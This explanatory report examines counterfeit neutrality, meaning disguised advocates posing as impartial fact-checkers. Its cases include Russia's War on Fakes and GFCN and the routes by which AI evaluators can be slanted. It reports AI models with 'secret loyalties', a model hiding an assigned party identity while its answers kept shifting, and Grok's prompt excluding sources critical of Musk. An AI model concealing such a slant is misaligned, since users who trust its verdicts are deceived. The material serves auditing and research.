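# Counterfeit Neutrality and How to Tell Impartial AI Evaluators from Disguised Advocates

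## What is counterfeit neutrality, and how does it differ from ordinary bias?

Counterfeit neutrality is the false appearance of impartiality in an evaluator that someone has made to favour one side. Suppose a news site runs an AI fact-checker during an election. It judges easy claims accurately whoever makes them, marking an invented unemployment figure false and a correctly quoted vote true. But it is slanted on disputable claims, such as that a tax cut "paid for itself" or that a candidate "supported" a bill she voted for once and against twice. It tends to rate these claims "mostly true, needs context" when party A makes them and "misleading" when party B does. Every verdict comes with sources and a sensible explanation. A reader who tests the system on facts she already knows will find it right each time, and may then trust it on the disputable claims too.

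None of those verdicts needs to contain a false sentence. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, lists ways to deceive using only true facts, including leaving out key facts, cherry-picking examples and questioning the credibility of sources. Even word order can mislead. Saying that a speech contained controversial claims but went down well leaves a different impression from saying that it went down well but contained controversial claims. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, use a similar example to argue that a writer could defend each such choice on its own, and that the bias shows only when the choices are taken together.

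Readers value neutrality, which gives people a reason to fake it. Researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford showed 10,000 Americans AI answers to political questions, and the respondents preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, The Washington Post).

An evaluator is a person, organisation or AI system that issues verdicts, ratings or fact-checks on which others rely. It is impartial if it applies the same standards to every side, whatever the resulting verdicts. Under Bernard Gert's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) discusses, someone is impartial only towards a particular group and in a particular respect, and what they do in that respect must not be influenced by which members of the group gain or lose. So a fact-checker could be impartial between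 parties in how it rates claims but partial in which claims it chooses to check. Brad Hooker prefers to ask whether someone applies a rule impartially. On his account, a person fails to do so if favouritism at least sometimes guides them away from the distinctions that the rule treats as decisive. The rule in fact-checking is to separate true claims from false ones, so a party that makes more false claims will do worse even if the fact-checker is impartial.

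Fact-checkers have a similar standard. In *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) requires the organisations it vets to hold equivalent claims to the same standards of evidence, regardless of who made them. The IFCN also refuses membership to any organisation whose editorial work a state, party or politician controls.

Slant is a measurable tendency to favour one side, whether or not anyone intended it. Strong opinions alone are not slant. Phan and colleagues observe that a person who hates cats is not biased against them if she hates all animals equally. By the same reasoning, a fact-checker that is equally harsh on everybody has no slant. A disguised advocate is an evaluator that claims to be impartial although someone has made it favour one side. The side it favours is called the beneficiary and need not be a political party. *Corporate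 Loyalty* (2026) reports that some AI models play down controversies about the companies that built them, though the pattern shows up only in fairly large statistical tests. The tests did not find it for Alibaba, Meta or Google.

A slanted evaluator is biased in the ordinary sense, but it is a case of counterfeit neutrality only if the people behind it intended the slant and hid that intention.

### Four evaluators with similar answers

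Four quite different evaluators could produce the election fact-checker's record.

| Evaluator | Favours one side? | On purpose? | Claims to be impartial? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open advocate | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accidentally slanted evaluator | Yes | No | Usually |
| Disguised advocate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Impartial evaluator with lopsided verdicts | No | – | Yes |

Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing social network Gab, is an open advocate. Gab advertises it as "built with Christian values and conservative principles", so nobody who reads that description should expect it to be impartial. But the description is a poor guide to its answers. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave seven chatbots two political quizzes and found Arya the most conservative. It rated Democrats 20 out of 100 and Republicans 70. When Schaul asked Arya policy questions in 2026,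 it gave left-leaning arguments 12 times more often than right-leaning ones. The questions differed, and perhaps the versions did too, but a declared purpose does not settle how a model behaves.

American procurement policy already treats open and concealed advocacy differently. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14319* (2025) requires federal agencies to buy only language models whose developers do not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in the outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them. A partisan chatbot could therefore pass that test only if its advocacy were open rather than disguised.

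Accidental slant can be large. In a study summarised by the University of Zurich, four language models made 192,000 ratings of statements on controversial topics. With no author named, the models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. When the researchers attributed the statements to Chinese people, every model agreed with the statements less. The effect was especially marked in a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, so it was probably not planned.

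A model's answers often don't show whether anyone intended their slant. In Schaul's test, for example, 80% of the answers from OpenAI's model presented only left-leaning arguments. OpenAI replied that it builds ChatGPT to be objective by default and that it could not reproduce the result. Intent is also unclear in the case of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 users found that it looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recounts that xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. If that is right, the behavior benefited Musk without anyone having arranged it.

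AI safety researchers use a related term, "secret loyalty", for cases that are deliberate and hidden. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a model with a secret loyalty as one that advances a specific actor's interests without anyone disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. The term is broader than "disguised advocate", since a secretly loyal model might write sabotaged software and never judge anything. The research agenda also requires that someone caused the loyalty on purpose, which excludes Grok 4 if xAI's account is true. Disguised advocates also exist outside AI, such as the imitation fact-checkers that several states have run. A language model can keep up the disguise when told to. In an experiment in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a model instructed to adopt a party identity and hide it stopped mentioning the identity in its reasoning,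 but its answers continued to shift.

Careless suspicion harms impartial evaluators whose verdicts are lopsided. The IFCN noted in its transparency report for 2020 that the parties in a country rarely produce equal numbers of checkable claims, and warned members against false balance.

### How a language model gets its behaviour

Developers first collect and filter a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and train a model on it to learn patterns of language and a broad range of information. They then fine-tune the model by training it further on chosen examples or rewarding the outputs that human raters prefer. Whoever turns the model into a product can add filters, web access and databases of recent facts, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The operator usually also writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users do not normally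 see. An answer therefore depends on the model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training) and on the text it receives: the system prompt, the user's question and any sources retrieved by a search. Slant can enter at any of these points, though not always as planned. When the Brookings researchers tested Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's network Truth Social, it cited only a handful of conservative-leaning outlets, yet its quiz answers came out left of centre.

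An outsider sees little of this. Black-box access lets a tester question a system and read its answers, but not see its weights, training data or instructions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) ranks it as the weakest form of access to a trained model and argues that auditors should have at least that much, because it yields evidence about the actual system in use. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues for more, and distinguishes white-box access to the model's internal workings from "outside-the-box" access to the code, data and documents behind it. With black-box access alone, a tester could measure how often the election fact-checker sides with party A, but she would have to see the system prompt to learn whether an employee had typed "go easy on party A" into it.

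### Can there be a counterfeit if nothing is perfectly neutral?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no AI system can be completely neutral about politics. Their philosophical reasons are that holding up neutrality as an ideal already endorses values such as tolerance and civility, that the midpoint between left and right is itself a political position, and that staying silent helps whichever side is stronger. They add that nobody could confirm a system was neutral, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and nobody can fully discern another person's intent. Their technical reasons are that training data and human ratings carry human biases, and that a model's outputs vary by chance, so a model that was neutral on average could still sometimes give a biased answer.

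The executive order shows how contested the word "neutrality" is. It demands "ideological neutrality" and also lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts of an ideology that distorts AI. The Brookings researchers read this as pressure to make models more conservative under the guise of neutrality. The order's drafters and critics might therefore disagree about whether a model that satisfied it was neutral.

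Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, which, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they hold "can be a matter of degree". Four concern single answers: refusing, answering a nearby question, presenting all reasonable views, or labelling the answer as biased. Three concern a whole system, which might treat all users and topics alike, mirror each user's leaning, or come with a published account of its biases. The last is a market of many differently biased systems. Each has drawbacks. For example, a single refusal is safe and fair taken alone, but a model that refuses only one side's questions is biased as a system.

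Uniform neutrality, written M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), is the approximation closest to impartiality as defined above. Here M is the system, x is a question, and K and L are two sets of background details, such as the user's identity or location. The answer should stay roughly the same when only those details change. The idea also extends to topics, so a system should express similar sentiments when asked how it feels about Trump and about Obama. Mirroring the user would disqualify an evaluator, because its verdict on a claim would then depend on who was asking.

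Stray offers a rival standard, "maximum equal approval". The best answer to a controversial question is the one that the largest possible share of each side would call a fair account of its view, with the shares equal. An advantage of this standard is that a survey can measure it. The share might be low on the most bitter topics, and Stray guesses that the best answer to whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might win approval from only 20% of each side. The standard suits overviews of a debate better than verdicts, because a fact-checker that correctly rates a popular claim false may lose the approval of everyone who believed it.

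The impossibility argument weakens the idea of counterfeit neutrality less than its title suggests. Neutrality can be faked even if it is never perfect, just as a shopkeeper can rig a scale that was never exact. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports that John Rawls separated neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and held that neutrality of effect was impossible. An impartial evaluator does not need neutrality of effect. Its verdicts will help somebody, but it can still hold both parties to one standard, at least approximately, which a disguised advocate only pretends to do. Fisher and colleagues raise a more difficult problem about intent. If nobody can fully discern it, the line between an accidentally slanted evaluator and a disguised advocate will always be the hardest to draw.

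### What ten rulings can show

A small calculation shows roughly how much an observer can learn from verdicts alone. Suppose one evaluator in ten is a disguised advocate for A and the rest are impartial. On close calls, an impartial evaluator sides with A half the time, and an advocate does so 70% of the time. An observer finds that eight of one evaluator's ten close calls went to A.

An advocate produces a given sequence of eight rulings for A and two for B with probability 0.7⁸ × 0.3², or about 0.0052. For an impartial evaluator the figure is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098. The first number is about 5.3 times the second, so the record multiplies the odds of advocacy by 5.3:

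odds after = 1/9 × 5.3 ≈ 0.59, which is a probability of about 37%.

Among 1,000 evaluators, about 23 of the 100 advocates and 40 of the 900 impartial ones would rule for A exactly eight times in ten. Most evaluators with this suspicious-looking record are therefore impartial. Seven rulings out of ten, the average for an advocate, would raise the probability that an evaluator is an advocate to only 20%. The same rate over a longer record, 35 rulings out of 50, would raise it to 87%.

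All of this assumes that the cases are evenly balanced on their merits, so that an impartial evaluator would side with A half the time. If A had the better argument in 60% of them, and impartial evaluators ruled accordingly while advocates still sided with A 70% of the time, the original eight rulings out of ten for A would leave the probability at about 18%. The calculation also treats the rulings as independent, which is doubtful when one model makes them all.

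It also leaves out accidental bias. Suppose that of every ten evaluators, one is a disguised advocate for A, two lean towards A just as strongly by accident, and seven are impartial. An evaluator that rules for A in eight cases out of ten is then about 69% likely to be slanted, but only 23% likely to be a disguised advocate. More rulings at the advocate's rate would push the first figure towards 100%. The second could never pass one in three, because verdicts alone can't distinguish a disguised advocate from an evaluator that leans by accident.

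## How have states imitated fact-checkers, and how were they exposed?

Russian state bodies have published imitation fact-checks since at least 2017, when the Foreign Ministry opened a web page called Unreliable Publications and the state broadcaster RT started a similar project, FakeCheck. According to Anastasovska in *Fake Russian fact-checkers spread propaganda about the war in Ukraine*, the disinformation researcher Ben Nimmo judged that none of the ministry's first 11 stories was credible and that four of RT's first nine articles were incorrect or poorly supported. Both projects carried their owners' names, so a wary reader could discount them. Some later projects hid their owners, and one presented itself as a professional association.

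### From Coronafake to War on Fakes

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Russian state sponsored Coronafake, which asked users to collect news reports that contradicted official accounts, for example on casualty figures. The project used the government's own figures as the standard for judging those reports. *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (Asmolov, 2026) describes such projects as participatory propaganda.

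Lapsha.Media also invites users to report suspected fakes. The site belongs to ANO Dialog Regions, the sister organisation of ANO Dialog, a nonprofit that Moscow's information technology department founded in 2019. In *Искусственный интеллект в эпоху постправды*, a Moscow State University lecture on AI and fact-checking, Назаренко says that government agencies both report suspected fakes to the site and help check them, so an agency could help check a story that it had itself reported.

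War on Fakes appeared on Telegram on 23 February 2022, the day before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By May it had more than 700,000 subscribers and websites in six languages, according to *How Russia employs fake fact-checking in its disinformation arsenal*, by DFRLab, the digital forensics lab of the American think tank the Atlantic Council. Like real fact-checkers, War on Fakes stamped "fake" in red across the pictures it disputed. Its manifesto promised "unbiased information".

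DFRLab found that Russian outlets of this type mixed accurate or partly accurate checks with false rebuttals of real news. They also "debunked" forgeries that they falsely accused Ukraine of spreading. The accurate checks earned trust for the rest, much like the election fact-checker's easy claims.

One of the false rebuttals concerned an apartment block in Dnipro, where a missile killed 46 people. Ukrainian officials and outside experts identified the missile as a Russian Kh-22 cruise missile, a type that Ukraine cannot operate. War on Fakes claimed "exclusively" that a Ukrainian air defence missile had destroyed the building.

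Its creators called themselves only "administrators of several Russian non-political Telegram channels". Anastasovska found no named authors, masthead, address or contact details on the site. A ministry that shares a check by supposedly independent experts gains credibility that its own press release would lack. Russia's Defence Ministry shared the channel's posts dozens of times, and Russian embassies did so hundreds of times. But DFRLab cautioned in 2022 that it could not prove that all the outlets belonged to one strategy. DW's *Fact check* (2025) reports that the European Union sanctioned ANO Dialog in 2023 for spreading disinformation and for running War on Fakes.

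### The Global Fact-Checking Network

On 20 November 2024, at the Dialogue on Fakes 2.0 forum in Moscow, the state news agency TASS and ANO Dialog Regions signed a memorandum to create the Global Fact-Checking Network (GFCN). World Youth Festival's *Dialogue on Fakes 2.0 Forum Presented Concept of International Fact-Checking Association* (2024) gives the organisers' account. Maria Zakharova, the Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman, announced the network's website in April 2025.

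GFCN is much more open than War on Fakes about who is behind it. TASS names itself as a founder, and the programme of the following year's forum, ANO Dialog's *Dialog about Fakes 3.0* (2025), lists Vladimir Tabak, the head of ANO Dialog, as GFCN's president. The Lithuanian site Respublica reports that Timofey Vasiliev, who heads GFCN's strategy department, was also behind War on Fakes.

GFCN's disguise is its claim to exist for "objective and unbiased verification of information". But according to EDMO's *Putin's new plan to undermine fact-checking*, GFCN's future president, Tabak, told the founding forum that its first goal was to unite fact-checkers "who share our views and values", and he ruled out working with the existing networks. His public remarks revealed GFCN's intent, so nobody had to infer it from its verdicts.

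The imitation begins with GFCN's name, which differs by one letter from that of the IFCN, the network that the Poynter Institute, an American journalism school, founded in 2015. Media analysts in several European countries found GFCN's visual style and terminology almost identical to the IFCN's, according to Anastasovska's *Imitation or disinformation*. GFCN also has a code of conduct, a roster of experts and a training library that TASS's *Global Fact-Checking Network publishes over 100 free training resources* credits to more than 95 experts from 47 countries. Diplomats helped to recruit members. The Russian Embassy in Nepal's *On the Code of Responsible Fact-Checking* invites readers to apply by email and describe their experience "in free form".

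### What the codes require

The IFCN wrote its code partly in response to imitators. When 35 organisations from 27 countries signed the first version, Poynter (2016) complained that partisan groups in some countries had "hijacked the term" to make their views look impartial.

The GFCN's *Code of responsible fact-checking* (2024) resembles the Western codes most closely in its stated principles, under which fact-checkers should be objective, explain their methods and correct their errors. It looks hastily assembled, because the same long paragraph on human rights appears under two of its ten principles. It differs more from the Western codes in the rules that an outsider could enforce. The table compares it with the IFCN's code and the *Code of Standards* of the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN).

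| | GFCN | IFCN | EFCSN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who may sign or join | Anyone may sign, including bloggers | Registered organisations that regularly publish fact-checks | Registered organisations, or units within them, that averaged four fact-checks a month over the past year |
| Ownership | No rule | Publish legal form or ownership, and who controls editorial decisions | The same, plus anyone holding over 5% of the shares |
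| Funding | No rule | Independent organisations publish every source of 5% or more of revenue | Publish the main sources, and show assessors smaller ones |
| Corrections | Remedy errors, with a check by GFCN bodies | Publish a corrections policy and correct openly | Add a note to the original article and keep a public record of corrections |
| Outside assessment | None; GFCN makes random checks itself | Independent assessors apply 31 criteria | Two external assessors, neither of whom knows who the other is |
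| Scrutiny of all sides | Try to be neutral; no rule on choosing targets | Do not unduly concentrate on one side | Do not focus unduly on one party or side |

GFCN's code also contains a principle on the "harmonization of national interests" and promises expert support to national legislatures and governments. It does not bar a state from controlling a member's editorial work. If members disagree about a verdict or have a conflict of interest, GFCN's management helps form a committee to settle the matter. A member who disagreed with the Russian account of the war would therefore take the dispute to a body run by the head of ANO Dialog.

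GFCN's code tells fact-checkers to disclose their sources and methods and to assess how reliable a source is. Rosauro (2025), writing for the Brazilian fact-checker Lupa, therefore overstates the difference from Western codes in saying that GFCN imposes no criteria for citing sources. But GFCN's code does not ask for primary sources or for a second source, as both Western codes do.

The Western codes have weaknesses too. EFCSN acknowledges that neither its assessors nor its governing body can verify members' statements about their ownership and finances. It can punish a false statement only if the truth comes out. The governing body admits members by a two-thirds vote and doesn't have to follow the assessors' opinions. A disguised advocate with good paperwork might be admitted, though it would have to lie about specific facts that a journalist or a former employee could later disprove.

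### Testing GFCN's articles

An organisation with a poor code can still publish sound work, so its articles need to be checked separately. DW's reporters compared a GFCN article on the Romanian elections with its stated source, the European Union's 2024 Eurobarometer survey. According to the article, only 22% of Romanians supported aid to refugees, 14% backed the EU's actions on Ukraine and 13% favoured Ukraine's candidacy for membership. DW found that the survey's real figures were significantly higher, which undercut the article's main argument. The survey is public, so readers could have checked the figures themselves.

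A second article used mostly true facts. It called the Soros family the "shadow organizer" of protests against Donald Trump in April 2025 because groups involved had received grants from the Open Society Foundations, which George Soros founded. Two of the organising groups had received such grants, but the money supported their general work, both had dozens of other funders, and the article ignored the rest of the coalition behind the protests.

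GFCN's dispute with Maldita, a Spanish fact-checker, may be the most revealing example. Trump had said that only 4% of Ukrainians supported President Volodymyr Zelensky. Maldita rated this false, citing a poll by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology. GFCN objected that telephone polls are neither anonymous nor representative, and sided with Trump. As Rosauro points out, GFCN cited no survey that it considered reliable. Telephone polls in wartime do have problems, but a fact-checker that rejects a poll for weak methods shouldn't then accept a figure with no method behind it. Both Western codes forbid this unequal treatment of equivalent claims.

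GFCN sometimes breaks its own rules. Nilsson-Julien notes in *Russia launches fact-checking website which conceals pro-Kremlin narratives* that GFCN's code tells fact-checkers to keep personal opinions out of their published work. But one article had a line at the bottom saying that it reflected the author's personal position. The article called the seizure of civilian homes in Mariupol, a Ukrainian city under Russian occupation, "legal", and didn't mention the occupation or the displacement of the residents.

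The choice of subjects is also lopsided. Rosauro counted 60 items on the site by 22 August 2025, of which only 19 were fact-checks. Seventeen of the 60 attacked the European Union, and the collection contained at least 95 criticisms of news outlets, fact-checkers and social media platforms. Russia was not a frequent target. This record alone can't establish bias, since a specialist in Western media errors would also publish mostly about Western media. But GFCN presents itself as a global checker of information, and its code sets no limit on how narrow its selection can be.

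### Circular citation

In circular citation, an outlet quotes a source that it controls or helped to create, and other outlets repeat the quotation as independent confirmation. TASS can do this with GFCN, which it co-founded. In September 2026 a Romanian GFCN expert told TASS that Russia was the main target of fake news in European media. Her evidence was that she saw such material everywhere, "in taxis, at work". The Russian news site Lenta.ru ran the story as *В Ассоциации фактчекинга назвали причину фейковых новостей о России в европейских СМИ* (2026), a headline that attributes the claim to the fact-checking association. Lenta.ru did not mention TASS's role in founding the association.

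A more serious case concerns Bucha, a town near Kyiv where Russian troops killed civilians in 2022. In a second article, Rosauro (2025) points to extensive evidence of the massacre that The New York Times published. On 17 September 2026, Zakharova told journalists that Ukraine had presented dead soldiers as civilian victims and that fact-checkers from various countries were investigating. Рассейкина (2026) reported her remarks in *Захарова заявила о фальсификации данных о погибших в Буче* for Russian state television's news site.

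GFCN's findings about the names on the Bucha memorial appeared on 2 October. Ведомости's *Ассоциация по фактчекингу нашла имена боевиков среди «мирных жителей Бучи»* (2026) reported 57 Ukrainian servicemen and 26 unofficial combatants. *На мемориале "мирным жителям" в Буче обнаружили имена погибших за пределами города* (2026), in the Russian government's newspaper Российская газета, added 42 people who had died in nearby Hostomel and Irpin, and another 73 people GFCN could find no trace of online. Six days later Российская газета, citing TASS, which cited GFCN, wrote that at least 198 people on the memorial were not civilians. The next day Zakharova said new research confirmed Moscow's earlier doubts, according to Sputnik Србија's *Москва* (2026).

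The newspaper's own reports contradict its claim about the 198. The four groups add up to exactly that number:

57 + 26 + 42 + 73 = 198.

GFCN alleged that only the first two groups, 83 people in all, had any part in the fighting. The 42 died in a different town from the one in the memorial's title, which has no bearing on whether they were civilians. GFCN suggested that the 73 might be invented because they had left no digital trace, but some real people, especially old people, leave none. Even if GFCN were right about all 83, soldiers' names on a memorial would not show that the killings of civilians never happened.

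The reports in three Russian outlets all traced back to GFCN, and the Foreign Ministry had announced the conclusion two weeks before the count appeared. A reader who saw those reports and then heard the same story from the ministry might have thought it had four separate sources.

### GFCN's case against its critics

GFCN and its supporters say that the bias is on the other side. Zakharova accused Western fact-checkers of "biased pseudo-fact-checking", and GFCN complains in its code that governments and technology companies promote verification rules that carry preconceptions and follow the political climate. GFCN calls the accusations against it politically motivated. It made a similar complaint when Google, citing export restrictions and sanctions, blocked its account on 19 November 2026. GFCN replied that it was not under any sanctions (Миронов, 2026, *Международные фактчекеры объявили,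 что Google незаконно заблокировал их аккаунт*). But ANO Dialog is under both American and European sanctions.

This complaint is partly fair, because many of GFCN's critics are its competitors. Lupa and Truthmeter, the North Macedonian service Anastasovska writes for, both belong to the IFCN, and Maldita chaired the EFCSN while it was criticising GFCN. The German government funds DW. Readers should know about these interests, but they do not change what the Eurobarometer found, and anyone who distrusts DW can look up the survey.

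Alexandre Guerreiro, a Portuguese lawyer and GFCN member, offers a better defence. He challenged critics to identify particular publications and state what in them was untrue, which DW had already done. He also proposed a test, saying that propagandists start from an answer and look for supporting material, whereas GFCN starts from a question. The Bucha investigation does badly on that test. Zakharova gave the answer on 17 September, and a GFCN contributor, Tim Anderson, had called the massacre a "scam" more than a year earlier. The order of events isn't conclusive, since she may have seen early results from the fact-checkers she mentioned, but that would mean a government spokeswoman announced a supposedly independent network's findings before the network did.

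Angie Drobnic Holan, the IFCN's director, proposed a different test to DW. She said professional fact-checkers must be free to publish findings that contradict their government, and she was "highly dubious" that GFCN allowed this. GFCN could answer her by publishing one prominent fact-check that contradicted the Kremlin on an issue important to it.

### Does GFCN use AI?

Andrey Kondrashov, the head of TASS, told a Russian-Chinese media forum in Beijing that GFCN uses AI to identify false information and trace where it began. Asmolov warns against treating this claim as evidence that such a system is fully operational. He reads it as a statement of intent that shows how Russian officials want people to see the network.

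Dialog Regions built Zephyr, which combines several machine learning models to detect manipulated audio and video. In September 2025 the Foreign Ministry said that a video of Zakharova was a deepfake, and Dialog Regions then told TASS that Zephyr had found lip-syncing and a synthetic voice in it. TASS's *Zephyr system detects deepfake technology in footage featuring Zakharova* gives no error rate. On the same day, TASS's *Experts explain how to spot deepfakes using fabricated Zakharova footage* quoted a GFCN specialist's advice to watch the eyes. The ministry, the developer and the GFCN were hardly independent of one another, though the verdict may well have been correct.

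Zephyr also does a different job from the one Kondrashov described. A deepfake detector can detect that someone altered a recording, but it can't determine whether Romanians support Ukraine or who killed the people of Bucha. Neither Kondrashov nor TASS described a model that judges claims like these.

### Imitators outside Russia

Asmolov reports that fact-checkers associated with the Iranian government presented AI-modified protest images as evidence that the protests themselves were staged "Western propaganda". They were right about the images, but their conclusion was false. People often enhance or invent pictures of real events, so a fact-checker could judge every image correctly and still mislead. An audit that scored only the verdicts on the images would not detect this.

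EU DisinfoLab (2021), a research group in Brussels, studied several sites in Spain whose names played on those of two established fact-checkers, Maldita and Newtral. One of them, Bendita, seemed to offer itself as an alternative to Maldita, while the Newtrola sites mocked Newtral and made political attacks. None of the sites followed professional fact-checking methods, though all claimed to verify content. EU DisinfoLab could not establish who ran them.

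On 19 November 2019 Boris Johnson and Jeremy Corbyn, the leaders of Britain's two largest parties, debated on ITV. For about the length of the debate, the Conservative Party's press office renamed its verified Twitter account "factcheckUK", replaced the party's branding and posted rebuttals of Corbyn. The account kept its handle, @CCHQPress, and James Cleverly, the party's chairman, argued that this made its nature clear. Full Fact, an independent British fact-checker, called the renaming misleading, and Twitter warned the party that it would act if this happened again.

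Cleverly was right that the evidence was on the screen, but only people who knew that CCHQ stood for Conservative Campaign Headquarters would have understood the handle. The new name appeared in bold, beside a badge that Twitter gave to accounts whose identity it had confirmed.

### Which signs were visible on day one?

An outsider could have spotted some of the signs immediately, while others took months of output or an official investigation.

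| Sign | Imitator | When an outsider could check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A party's handle under a neutral name | factcheckUK | At once |
| No named authors, masthead or contact details | War on Fakes | At once |
| State news agency and sister body of a sanctioned organisation as founders | GFCN | At once |
| Code with no rules on ownership, funding or outside assessment | GFCN | At once |
| Figures that do not match the cited survey | GFCN | When the article appeared |
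| Heavy promotion by embassies and ministries | War on Fakes | Within weeks |
| Targets almost all on one side | GFCN | After some months |
| Founders and officials citing the network as independent | GFCN | Once such stories had accumulated |
| Identity of a hidden operator | War on Fakes | 2023, when the EU named it |

Honest organisations can fail some of the quick checks. Absence from the IFCN's and EFCSN's member lists is weak evidence against a new organisation, because the EFCSN doesn't admit organisations until they have published regularly for a year. GFCN would have been missing from the EFCSN's list in April 2025 even if it had been scrupulous.

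State funding alone is also a poor guide to whether a fact-checker is genuine. The IFCN admits state-funded organisations if its assessor finds a clear separation between the funder and editorial decisions. The founders' role in GFCN matters more, because its president runs one of the founding organisations and no outside body checks the network's work.

Anonymity can also have an innocent explanation. A fact-checker in Belarus might have good reason to hide its staff's names, and the EFCSN lets members withhold such details from the public if disclosure could lead to violence. Those members must still give the details to the assessors and the governing body. War on Fakes did not submit to any such check, and it had little to fear from a government whose embassies were promoting it.

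## How can an AI evaluator come to favour one side without saying so?

Slanting an AI evaluator takes less work than running an imitation fact-checker such as GFCN, where somebody has to write each misleading article. One change to the evaluator's training, instructions or sources can affect thousands of verdicts, and the person who makes that change doesn't have to work for the company that runs the evaluator. Slant can enter in five places.

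| Route | Who controls it | Trace it can leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | The developer, and anyone who publishes enough text | Answers that change with the language of the question |
| Fine-tuning | The developer, or anyone who has the model's weights | A difference between the model before and after |
| System prompt | The operator, and any employee who can edit it | The text of the prompt, if it leaks or the operator publishes it |
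| Output filter | The operator, sometimes under government rules | Refusals, or an answer that disappears from the screen |
| Retrieved sources | The operator's search system, and anyone whose pages it finds | Citations, if the evaluator shows them |

### Training data

A government that controls its country's press also controls much of the text from which a model learns about that country. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language material. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

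The team then trained Llama-2-13b, an open-weight model from Meta, further on state-coordinated articles. After as few as 6,400 articles, the retrained model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80% of the time when prompted in Chinese.

Commercial developers rarely publish their training data, so the team could only look for the same effect in their models' answers. In a blinded comparison, nine annotators judged answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English. They rated the answer to the Chinese version as more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 75.3% of the time. Newer models showed the same pattern. A comparison across 37 countries also found that models described governments more favourably in the country's own language where the press was less free. That result is a correlation, and repression could produce it without any state media,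 by discouraging people from criticising their rulers online.

Leading chatbots also spread pro-China falsehoods more often in Mandarin (33% of the time) than in English (24%), according to *Reports* by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites.

An American company has no obvious reason to make its model more favourable to the Chinese government when used in Chinese, so the developer probably didn't intend this slant. A government could still exploit it by publishing articles for models to learn from. Many governments could do this, since *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies state media from 136 countries in training collections.

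### Fine-tuning

The Llama experiment also shows that someone who has a finished model's weights can shift the model with very little text. Someone can likewise corrupt an AI judge, a model that scores the outputs of people or other models, through a small part of its training data.

In China, the state tells developers which side their models should favour. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes rules from 2023 that require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image. Companies must screen out illegal content and retrain their models to prevent it, and services that could shape public opinion must pass a security assessment before release.

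Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question a hundred times. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused to answer about 36% of the time and BaiChuan, another Chinese model, refused 60% of the time. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

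Gaps in the training text could explain some of this, because decades of censorship have removed many events from the Chinese web. But the Chinese models refused only somewhat less in English, and that difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models, which suggests that training text isn't the whole explanation. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that the Chinese companies restricted particular subjects and had not simply built weaker models. Pan and Xu caution that their observational study can't prove that the regulations caused the refusals. It also can't distinguish the effects of fine-tuning from those of a filter that blocks answers afterwards.

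The Chinese rules are public, so a well-informed user knows to expect some slant. But a user who is told that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist gets no hint that a rule might have influenced the answer.

### System prompts: Grok in 2025

An operator can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, without retraining the model. In February 2025 users got Grok to reveal that its prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone, and the company removed the instruction. Such an instruction is especially damaging in an evaluator, because the model can weigh the remaining evidence carefully and still favour the two men when the evidence against them has been excluded.

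On 14 May 2025 Grok's account on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had promoted similar claims. xAI said that somebody, whom it did not name, had made an unauthorised change to the prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor its answers around the clock.

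People noticed the May change within hours because Grok applied it to almost everything. An instruction that affected only questions about South Africa might have lasted much longer.

In July, Grok 4 was found to be looking up Musk's views. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the behaviour by asking which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and found nothing in the system prompt that told it to consult Musk. His finding fits xAI's account that nobody had intended the behaviour. xAI then added an instruction to the prompt not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

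An auditor who had read only Grok's prompt would have caught the February and May changes but missed the behaviour in July. Users found the July behaviour because the interface displayed Grok's searches. Publishing prompts is useful, but outsiders still have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use.

### Output filters and Russian chatbots

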